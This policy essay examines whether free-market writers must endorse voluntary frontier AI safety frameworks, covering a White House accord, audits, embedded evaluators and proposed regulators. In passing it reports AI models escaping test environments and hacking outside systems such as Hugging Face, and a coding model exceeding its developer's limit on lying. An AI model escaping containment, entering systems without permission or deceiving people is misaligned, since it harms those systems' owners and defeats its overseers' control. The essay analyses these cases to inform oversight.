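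### A framework nobody could read

On 4 August Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated testing framework. The public would not learn which companies it covered, which ones the government had invited to take part, what criteria the evaluators used, or which "trusted partners" could use models early.

*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) argued that this secrecy defeated the purpose of testing. An evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If something goes wrong, it should also help a business that builds on the model tell whether the business made a mistake or the model had a flaw that nobody could have foreseen. If the evaluation is secret, the public cannot judge whether the evaluators were competent or whether the company had friends in the White House. Secrecy also leaves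 open whether a developer can still be liable for a false safety claim after the government has approved the model.

Londoño accepted that the government should keep some details secret, such as those that would help someone plan a cyberattack. He thought it could do this with narrow restrictions and still publish its definition of a "covered model" and its criteria. He concluded that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none.

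Testing can be useful even if the public never hears about it, because public trust is only one of the possible benefits. Government experts may find a flaw that the developer then fixes, and early access may let partners repair their own systems before attackers get the same model. Still, none of this explains why the definitions must be secret, and a company that does not know whether the scheme covers its model cannot easily volunteer for it.

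The secrecy also made the scheme hard to assess as soft law. The FTC could count privacy notices because websites published them, and the NTSB could criticise NHTSA's guidance on driverless cars because anyone could read it. Outsiders could not examine the White House framework in either way. Critics other than libertarians also objected to the secrecy; De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, called the framework "secretive" in the title of her article.

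### A brokerage regulator for AI

Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. By mid-September both Amodei and Altman were saying AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

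Huddleston disagreed in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026), published by Cato on 14 September. She wrote that people had found better answers to such concerns than "shutting down innovation", answers that balance the risks and let the technology progress. This is consistent with the 2018 article she wrote with Hagemann and Thierer. But the people now asking for a slowdown ran the companies that would have to slow down, and an agreement among them to do so would be self-regulation.

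OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been talking for several weeks about common safety standards and an independent oversight body, according to *Historic Cooperation*, Fialkov's (2026) article in the Israeli trade publication People and Computers. The talks became public after Amodei published an essay about the pace of AI development.

The model for such a body was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private non-profit funded mainly by its members' fees. It writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects the firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business, because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn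 its penalties.

FINRA is therefore self-regulation backed by a good deal of hard law. Its legal basis dates from 1938, when Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC and police their members. If AI developers founded a similar body on their own, they could write rules and hire inspectors, but a company that disliked the rules could leave, as advertising networks left the Network Advertising Initiative. Developers already shared safety practices through the Frontier Model Forum, so a new body would add most if it could inspect its members and punish them. Rivals who agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law, and a statute could remove that risk.

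Kevin Frazier considered the idea for Cato in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (2026). He wrote that new governance should address clear market failures that affect AI research and adoption, or legal uncertainty that prevents important development. His wording mostly concerns obstacles to AI rather than protection for people it harms, such as someone whose computer a runaway model has hacked. However, economists would also call uncompensated harm to outsiders a market failure.

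The FINRA model raises a constitutional problem because courts are wary when Congress gives government power to a private body without enough public supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI regulator on the same model would probably need supervision by a government agency with real power to overrule it, which would make it less private than its supporters might hope.

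The signatories of the September accord agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards, but the accord did not create an oversight body. None of the deadlines they accepted in December concerned a joint regulator.

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September the leaders of six companies met President Trump at the White House and signed a single page of commitments. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 White House commitments, were not among the six companies.

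The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the wording. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's name for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

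Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
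3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories added that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, but that they would follow them either way. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. It has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

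The accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments, which ranged from marking AI-generated images to using AI against climate change. It is also easier to check in some respects, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor or named a board committee. The first layer responds directly to the summer's incidents, and the third adds an inspection by someone outside the company, which most of the weaker voluntary codes lacked.

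The auditor must assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. The four layers include no common threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, and they do not require a company to hold a model back. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies had at least promised to set thresholds and to stop if they could not stay below them. A company could satisfy the accord with modest controls, as long as they worked as intended. The accord is therefore most useful when a company also has a demanding safety framework, because an auditor could then check whether the company was following it. For example, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, a kind of lapse that an outside auditor should catch.

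A company also does not have to publish what its auditor finds. The signatories said the controls would give the public confidence, but people cannot gain much confidence from a report they never see, so Londoño's objection to the government's secret tests applies here too.

### The argument over the accord

The accord's defenders emphasised responsibility. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Huang said trust and innovation did not conflict, because safety was how companies earned trust. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the document as voluntary commitments that set out expectations, which is close to the textbook definition of soft law.

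Johnson also described a version of the pacing problem. He said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the conclusions of a House task force report on AI principles and possible legislation. He added that consensus in Congress was elusive. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation and notes that Trump still opposed such a law. The pacing problem therefore explains only part of the delay in Congress, because some of the people in charge did not want a statute.

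Trump relied on the companies' interest in avoiding disaster. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, and he predicted that the companies would police each other, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Nuclear utilities policed each other for much the same reason, but they used inspections, and the accord gives the AI companies no right to inspect one another.

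Two signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, were more cautious than Sacks and described the accord as only a start. Amodei said that AI had "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion.

Critics focused on enforcement. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) pointed out that the pact had no penalties and left the companies to police themselves. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that voluntary self-regulation would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change to the race that drives companies to put the public at risk.

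The history of earlier codes gives the Atlantic Council's view good support, but the accord does have some legal backing. If a company falsely claims to have working audits, the FTC can pursue it for deception. However, when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Shareholders of Google, Meta and Nvidia could also sue over false statements.

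Lawsuits over the incidents had also begun. A class action in California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer fraud law through the Hugging Face hack, and the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the model acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws applied. Thierer relies on courts as a backstop for soft law, and this case will test whether courts can fill that role when no employee chose to do the harm. The accord might also matter in court, since a judge or jury could ask why a company lacked controls that its leader had publicly promised.

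### Who audits the auditors?

Auditors soon criticized the third layer. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' technology and sells AI assurance services. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune article, she wrote that the accord had a giant loophole and asked who would audit the AI auditors. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN made a similar case three days later in *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), published by Federal News Network. He wanted rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

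Both work for firms that might gain business from stricter rules. But their argument fits the history of TRUSTe's privacy seals. Without a common standard, an AI company can hire a lenient auditor and still comply with the accord.

Financial auditing had the same weakness. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, investors learned that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. The next year Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which requires listed companies to assess their own financial controls and to have an independent board committee oversee the outside auditor. This arrangement closely resembles the accord's four layers. Congress also created a separate board to inspect and discipline auditors. The accord has no equivalent, though Dean Ball's plan for licensed private overseers does.

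Two of the signatories went further than the accord required. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six people from the testing group METR access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights.

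OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI systems. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These agreements improve on the accord's third layer mainly because the evaluators can publish. They also let outsiders see a company's daily work, which earlier evaluators could not do if they saw only a finished model. But the evaluators' position is weaker than that of the bank examiners they are compared to, because an AI company might not invite them back. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to the bank's records, so the bank cannot turn them away. METR's access to both companies is some protection, since an evaluator that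 depends on a single company has more reason to please it.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies added some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December each company would form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House named Musk's company SpaceX among the participants, whereas it was his company xAI that had signed in September.

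The deadlines make the accord easier to monitor, and they fix one of the main faults of the 2023 commitments, which had no deadlines. But the accord sets no date by which an auditor must finish its work. The companies will also only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

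The steps also come in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could help write the standards during that month, but it would then be judging its own advice. If the company writes them alone, it will be audited against standards it set for itself.

### Cato's advice to Congress

Londoño had criticised the government's testing scheme for its secrecy and hidden compulsion, but the accord had a public text and no visible sanctions. On 13 October he called the accord "in many ways a positive step". He wrote that it set out a way to reach a standard for self-regulation of frontier AI but left other governance questions unanswered.

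Londoño's other posts that month dealt with two problems that six companies could not have solved by signing an accord. One was state regulation, since the accord left the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois unchanged. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), a review of Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework for frontier AI, he wrote that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only as a single statute that preempted state laws. He called a patchwork of rules costly and "self-defeating".

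The other problem was the White House's power over the companies. A week after praising the accord, Londoño returned to the Fable dispute in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026). He argued that policymakers had moved quickly to restrain AI companies, but that the government's own power to punish those companies still had few clear limits. He considered such limits equally urgent, because without them officials could threaten constitutionally protected speech. The companies had promised to control their models, and Trump had signed the same page, but nothing in the four layers restricted what his administration could do to them. A developer could follow every step and still face export controls. The administration's power also makes it harder to tell how voluntary the accord was, since it had recently forced one of the companies to withdraw its best models.

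After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Londoño saw a chance for compromise. Many of the new members wanted heavy regulation, he wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (2026), but any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who preferred a light touch. He hoped this would lead to a modest law that addressed the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

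The veto could also work against Londoño. Overriding one takes two-thirds of both houses, so in practice Congress would need Trump's consent. Trump might well sign a bill that preempted state laws, since he had been asking for one. But the statute Londoño requested in July would also limit the White House's power to restrict AI models, which gives a president much less reason to sign it.

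## Does the record oblige these writers to endorse voluntary AI safety frameworks?

The consistency argument is a reconstruction, because these writers have not stated it themselves, but most of its premises come from their own work. It runs as follows:

1. These writers recommend voluntary codes over statutes for new technologies that change quickly.
2. Frontier AI is a new technology that changes quickly.
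3. A frontier safety framework is a voluntary code.
4. Anyone who recommends a type of arrangement must endorse a given example of it or point to a relevant difference.
5. These writers must therefore endorse frontier safety frameworks or point to a relevant difference.

The first premise needs qualifying because Thierer calls soft law second-best and makes an exception for the gravest risks. He supplied the premise about AI himself when he told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that national AI policy should build on the "winning bipartisan vision" Congress had for the internet in the 1990s. He therefore can't easily reply that lessons from the internet don't apply. Safety frameworks count as voluntary codes because a company writes its own and can change it. Premise 4 requires only a reason for treating one code differently from another. The dispute is therefore about whether these writers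 have such a reason and what endorsing a framework would involve.

### What "endorse" could mean

On the weakest reading, these writers must not object when a company adopts a framework. "Object" has to mean asking officials to stop or punish the company, since a libertarian can still call a company's policy foolish, as Andreessen does. The argument succeeds on this reading and needs little of the history of soft law, because a rule that lets a company launch a product without asking permission also lets the company withhold it.

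Thierer kept to this distinction in June 2026, after the government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market. He and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, opposed the government's escalating intervention "even if you disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026).

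On a stronger reading, the record obliges these writers to prefer voluntary frameworks to statutes, but whether it does depends on the statute. In May 2026 some officials wanted to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Londoño replied in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the government already had the tools it needed. NIST had published voluntary guidelines, and CAISI, its AI testing centre, had agreements with most frontier developers to test their models before launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also recommended CAISI's voluntary tests and wrote that the administration "does not need coercive authority". That September, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence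 Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026).

In each case the alternative was a licence, a ban or some other form of direct control. These writers have been more flexible about lighter laws. Thierer told Congress in September 2025 that it could consider federal transparency rules for AI safety, and Londoño asked for a statute seven weeks after his Examiner article. Dean Ball, the former Mercatus researcher, had already drafted one, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which combined transparency duties for frontier developers with common-law liability and a three-year learning period. The record therefore commits these writers to preferring voluntary frameworks over licences and bans, but not over every statute, least of all one that requires a company to publish a framework and keep to it.

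Preferring soft law to regulation does not oblige these writers to endorse voluntary frameworks in the strongest sense, which is urging companies to adopt them. Someone can think a voluntary code is better than a statute and still think a particular company needs neither. Most of Thierer's case for soft law compares it only with regulation.

There is a better argument for this conclusion, though it is also a reconstruction. A writer who tells Congress not to legislate because voluntary codes are working is relying on those codes. Thierer argued this way in his 2023 study, as did Londoño in May 2026, when he wrote that CAISI's agreements gave "some confidence" that someone independent had checked the companies' safety claims. If developers cancelled the agreements, Londoño's argument would fail, so he has a reason to ask them to keep the agreements.

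This obligation applies only to writers who have offered voluntary codes as a reason not to pass a law. That excludes Andreessen, who would rather have neither codes nor a law. Thierer and Londoño have already met part of the obligation. Thierer asked for better voluntary certification and audits in 2022, before any developer had published a frontier framework, and Londoño described the September 2026 accord as largely a positive step.

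### Pressure from officials

Several free-market writers have rejected premise 3, at least for codes negotiated with the government, arguing that a promise made under pressure is not voluntary. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner made this argument about the 2023 White House commitments. Clyde Wayne Crews, the critic of "regulatory dark matter", praised President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI for rejecting licences. But in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, he warned against arrangements that "transform voluntary collaboration into an unofficial system of AI governance".

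Londoño was more welcoming at first. He told PBS, in *Trump signs executive order*, that the order was "a step in the right direction", though he worried about how vaguely officials would choose which models to examine. Six weeks later, after the government had used export controls against Anthropic, he called the process a licensing system in disguise. By then the complaint was no longer confined to libertarians. The left-leaning Center for American Progress judged the framework "voluntary" in name only, and the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, noted that commentators across the political spectrum saw the controls as de facto licensing.

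The best reply to this objection is that rejecting codes made under any kind of government pressure would leave these writers with few successes to recommend. Video game ratings, the movement's best example of a code that worked, began under pressure from Congress, and Thierer himself thinks the threat of hard law can get companies to negotiate.

This reply does not rule out a narrower version. Pressure from a possible bill differs from pressure from an official who can use export controls without a published standard. Congress has to debate the bill and companies can argue against it in public, whereas a company cannot know what would satisfy the official. This distinction is also a reconstruction, but it fits what Londoño objected to. It rules out the June testing process but not company frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework two months after signing the White House commitments,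 which had not asked for one.

Even in the testing process, companies had some bargaining power. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*, officials shortened the review period from 90 days after AI companies pushed back, and the final order allowed up to 30. An earlier draft disclaimed any mandatory authority but still "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls" (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Companies that could obtain such changes were not simply following orders, although this bargaining power did not protect Anthropic three weeks later.

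### Codes that turn into law

Another reason to resist is that a voluntary code may later become mandatory. The clearest account of how this happens is *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group in Washington. Liu compares soft law to a sandcastle, which is quick to build but does not last. She wants policymakers to plan from the start how a voluntary scheme will become enforceable, and supports her case with one success and one failure.

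The successful example is NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework of 2014. Two years later, officials reorganized federal agencies' annual security audits around the framework's five headings. This needed no new law, and agencies already had staff responsible for the audits. In 2017 the first Trump administration told agencies to use the framework and gave them 90 days to report on their risks. An agency that did badly could lose part of its technology budget.

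Government contracts then spread the framework to the private sector. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states also passed laws giving organisations a defence against lawsuits over stolen data if their security follows a recognised standard such as NIST's. Liu points out that the framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole.

The failure is President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. The administration published a draft bill in 2015, three years after announcing the principles. Industry thought the bill would obstruct innovation, while privacy advocates complained that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. The bill found no sponsor in Congress. Liu attributes the difference to the government's leverage. Officials control federal agencies' budgets and can set conditions for contractors, but the government was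 not Facebook's customer. But the government buys a lot of AI, so Liu thinks it could repeat the cybersecurity approach with AI developers.

A libertarian can read this record as a warning that soft law leads to regulation, and AI policy offers more evidence. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that proposed rules for the most capable models, called industry self-regulation an important first step, with government intervention to follow. The September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* described the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces several requirements of the EU AI Act to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. California made safety frameworks a legal duty in 2025. The day after six companies signed the September 2026 accord, Open Magazine's *Super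 Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give it legal force.

Critics of the June order have made this objection. One commentator, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, called the order a mistake because it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". Extending the objection to frameworks that companies write for themselves is an inference, and the objection is less convincing there.

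Voluntary codes do not automatically harden into law. Liu writes that the transition "doesn't happen naturally", and the privacy bill failed although the president supported it. When a code does harden, it can take a form these writers might like. The state cybersecurity laws reward companies for complying with the standard rather than punishing them for ignoring it, much as Ball's plan would reward AI developers that accept a private overseer. Having no code may also lead to a worse law, because if a law is coming anyway, a working framework gives legislators a moderate text to copy, as it did with the state frontier laws.

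Part of the objection stands. Liu counts it as an advantage that the cybersecurity framework gained force through audits and contracts, without the slow process of passing a bill. Critics of regulatory dark matter consider that the worst way to make a rule, because Congress never votes on it and the companies affected may have no decision to challenge in court. These critics can consistently approve of a company's framework and oppose an agency that later makes it a condition of doing business. But they would have to stop presenting soft law simply as an alternative to statutes, since in several of these cases a statute later built on it.

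### Rules that suit large companies

Libertarians often suspect large companies of welcoming rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Nick Gillespie revived the point in *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026), written for Reason, the libertarian magazine where he is an editor. He recalled that Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that a company of Facebook's size had the resources to follow more rules, whereas compliance "might be harder for a smaller company getting started". OpenAI gave sceptics a newer example in June 2026 by publishing a blueprint for federal legislation on frontier AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision.

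Zuckerberg and Gillespie were discussing regulation. Applying their argument to a voluntary code goes beyond what they said, and it is harder to sustain because a company's framework applies only to that company. A start-up can ignore Google's thresholds without penalty. The history of online advertising suggests that the opposite problem is more common, since many companies stayed out of the Network Advertising Initiative and operated without its restrictions.

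A voluntary code can still burden small companies indirectly. A court may judge reasonable care by what large companies do, or a government buyer may require the same practices. The September accord requires an outside auditor and an independent board committee, which are minor expenses for Google but not for a company with 20 employees. But courts and officials would impose these burdens, and they could exempt small companies, as California did from the main duties in SB 53.

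The objection is strongest against schemes that only some companies can join. Crews warned in June against arrangements that "privilege selected firms", and the testing process gives "trusted partners", whose names are secret, early access to frontier models. A software company that gets a model weeks before its competitors has an advantage it did not earn in the market. That is a good reason to reject an invitation-only scheme, but not a document that any company can copy from a developer's website.

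### Precaution by another route

Thierer has asked Congress to stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models, and frontier safety frameworks depend on capability thresholds. Someone who shares his view might conclude that such thresholds are objectionable no matter who sets them. Andreessen comes closest to arguing this in print, but otherwise the objection to the frameworks themselves is inferred from these writers' views.

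Part of the answer is that Thierer distinguishes precaution as public policy from precaution that a business chooses. If a company is too cautious, it loses customers to its rivals, but a regulator's excessive caution stops every company.

Thresholds are also closer to permissionless innovation than strict precaution is, because the heavier duties begin only if tests show a dangerous capability. The resemblance ends once a model crosses the threshold, since the developer then has to make a case that the model is safe.

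Some thresholds are so narrow that few models would cross them. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticises Meta for asking whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe without explaining whether a rival's model or a small team of human experts would count as an alternative. A model must also have every capability that the scenario requires, so one that helps with only a single important step towards a weapon would not cross the threshold. A libertarian would find little precaution to object to in such thresholds, but they also do little to protect the public.

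The reply would weaken if all the leading developers agreed on a common threshold and refused to release anything above it. Customers could no longer turn to a less cautious rival, and the agreement would have much the same effect as a licence. The companies have not done this, even in the September accord.

### Approving the process but not the code

These writers can also reject premise 4. Someone can support voluntary codes in general and still think a particular one is bad, just as someone can believe in a free press without admiring every newspaper. This principle is a reconstruction, but Thierer has long followed it in practice. He supports multistakeholder talks and still counts the website labels and Do Not Track as failures. Londoño did something similar when he welcomed the testing process in June and condemned it in July.

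This is the best of the five objections. It defeats the claim that these writers must endorse every safety framework, and it matters more as such codes become more common. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December 2026) reports on the Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted after King Charles invited interested parties to a meeting in Scotland. The document sets out ten principles for "a human-centred approach" to AI, and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A supporter of soft law could approve of how the principles were produced, without a regulator, and still doubt that anyone will be able to tell whether a company has followed them.

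But premise 4 already allows for a relevant difference, so an objector has to say what separates a good code from a bad one. The movement can answer with its own conditions for soft law, which include a narrow question, agreed measures of success, public decisions and remedies when a code fails. Its members could therefore grade AI codes and publish the results, as the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute do from a different point of view. If they found that no existing code was good enough, they could not keep telling legislators that soft law was dealing with the problem, and would have to propose a better code or accept that the gap was real.

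### Five schemes compared

The objections apply to some schemes more than others. The table scores five schemes on four features that the movement's writers have praised in soft law or complained were missing. It also scores them on outside checking, which mattered a great deal in earlier industries. The scores are judgements, not published measurements. A scheme gets two points for having a feature, one for having it in part, and zero for lacking it.

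| Scheme | Freedom to leave | Public text | Open participation | Ease of revision | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own framework | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Government testing, June 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| California's SB 53 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A large developer can abandon its own voluntary framework or the 2023 commitments, as long as it doesn't mislead the public about doing so, but it can't opt out of SB 53 while it does business in California. The accord has no penalties, but it gets only one point for freedom to leave because the administration had recently used export controls against one of the signatories. That score may be too low, since nobody has shown that any company signed out of fear.

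Every scheme except government testing has a public text. The testing process is based on a published order, but the framework that Londoño criticised is secret, so it scores zero.

Participation covers who could help write the rules. SB 53 scores highest because legislators debated it in public, and companies and campaigners could argue for changes. A company writes its own framework, and the president and six companies signed the accord. The 2023 commitments get a point because nine more companies joined after the original seven.

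Officials can revise the testing framework at any time. A company can do the same with its own framework, though signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to publish their reasons. Changing joint promises takes wider agreement, but the accord's signatories added deadlines in nine weeks. SB 53 gets one point because amending the law would take a new bill, but each developer can change the framework it publishes under the law.

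Government experts examine models directly in the June process, which earns it the highest score for outside checking. The accord requires an outside auditor but gets only one point because, as former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. SB 53 allows California's attorney general to penalise a developer but does not require an audit. Under the 2023 commitments, outsiders would try to make models misbehave, but nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept their promises. A company's own framework gets one point because some developers invite outside evaluators in.

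Excluding freedom to leave, SB 53 scores six, the company framework and the 2023 commitments score five each, and the two schemes from 2026 score four each. The one-point lead means little, because changing a single score could remove it. The result for participation is harder to dismiss, because SB 53, the statute, best meets Hagemann's test of legitimacy, which is surviving argument among rivals and critics. No scheme in the table scores two points each for freedom to leave and outside checking.

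### Whether the record supports more than voluntary frameworks

Under the consistency argument, voluntary frameworks are the most these writers might have to accept. A critic could use the same record to argue that they should accept more. Their doctrine makes an exception for serious harm, and many of the voluntary codes that worked had the backing of a regulator, an insurer or a court.

Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss the exception in *Radical Optionality*. They name Thierer as a defender of permissionless innovation in AI and share some of his instincts: they oppose licensing and note that a 1992 law on home taping was mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. But they think support for leaving AI to the market usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful. They argue that an AI system with the military importance of nuclear fission would need some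 regulation, since nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. They also reject waiting until the danger is obvious, because a government needs years to hire experts, set up secure testing and create flexible powers.

Thierer could accept much of this, since he admits that some technologies need prior restraint and cites the nuclear treaties himself. The disagreement is over when that exception applies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026 a "warning shot." By Thierer's criteria for precaution, those incidents were tangible and immediate but not catastrophic. A biological weapon made with a model's help could be both catastrophic and irreversible, but experts disagree about how likely that is. Thierer's test does not settle either case, so he would weigh benefits against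 costs.

Officials cannot do that weighing without information. This leads to another reconstructed argument, which a libertarian should find hard to reject. Someone who would restrict a technology only after evidence of serious harm needs a reliable way to collect that evidence. Companies have reasons to keep their worst incidents quiet, and systematic crash reports for automated cars came only after NHTSA ordered them. A duty to report serious AI incidents restricts no model and requires no permission, and officials could use the reports to determine whether the exception applies. Such a duty is still hard law, and California, New York and Illinois already have versions of it.

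The case for a legal backstop is also strong, but less specific. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes between letting officials look at a model and being accountable for it. Accountability usually requires standards, openness, independent evaluation and a way to judge whether a company has kept its commitments. The organization runs self-regulation schemes for several industries, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the history of internet codes, driverless cars and nuclear power supports it. The paper adds that the FTC has already acted against companies such as DoNotPay and Air AI for unsupported claims about AI, though that power does little about a developer that promises almost nothing.

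A critic can draw only limited conclusions from this history, which covers perhaps a dozen industries. The codes for nuclear plants and video games had favourable commercial conditions as well as a regulator in the background, and nobody can say how much of their success came from the regulator. Binding rules have failed too, as the law against unsolicited email did. The record is a reason to back a safety framework with something enforceable, but it offers no evidence that a licensing agency would do this better than incident reports, independent audits or liability.

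These writers would also ask who controls the backstop. After the government acted against Anthropic, Thierer said the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted towards "taking down Anthropic", and he worried about what would happen to "politically unfavored actors", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but it is more about how to design a law than whether to have one. A statute could state which incidents a company must report, who may audit it, what penalties it faces and how it can appeal. Londoño found most of these provisions missing when he asked Congress to act in July.
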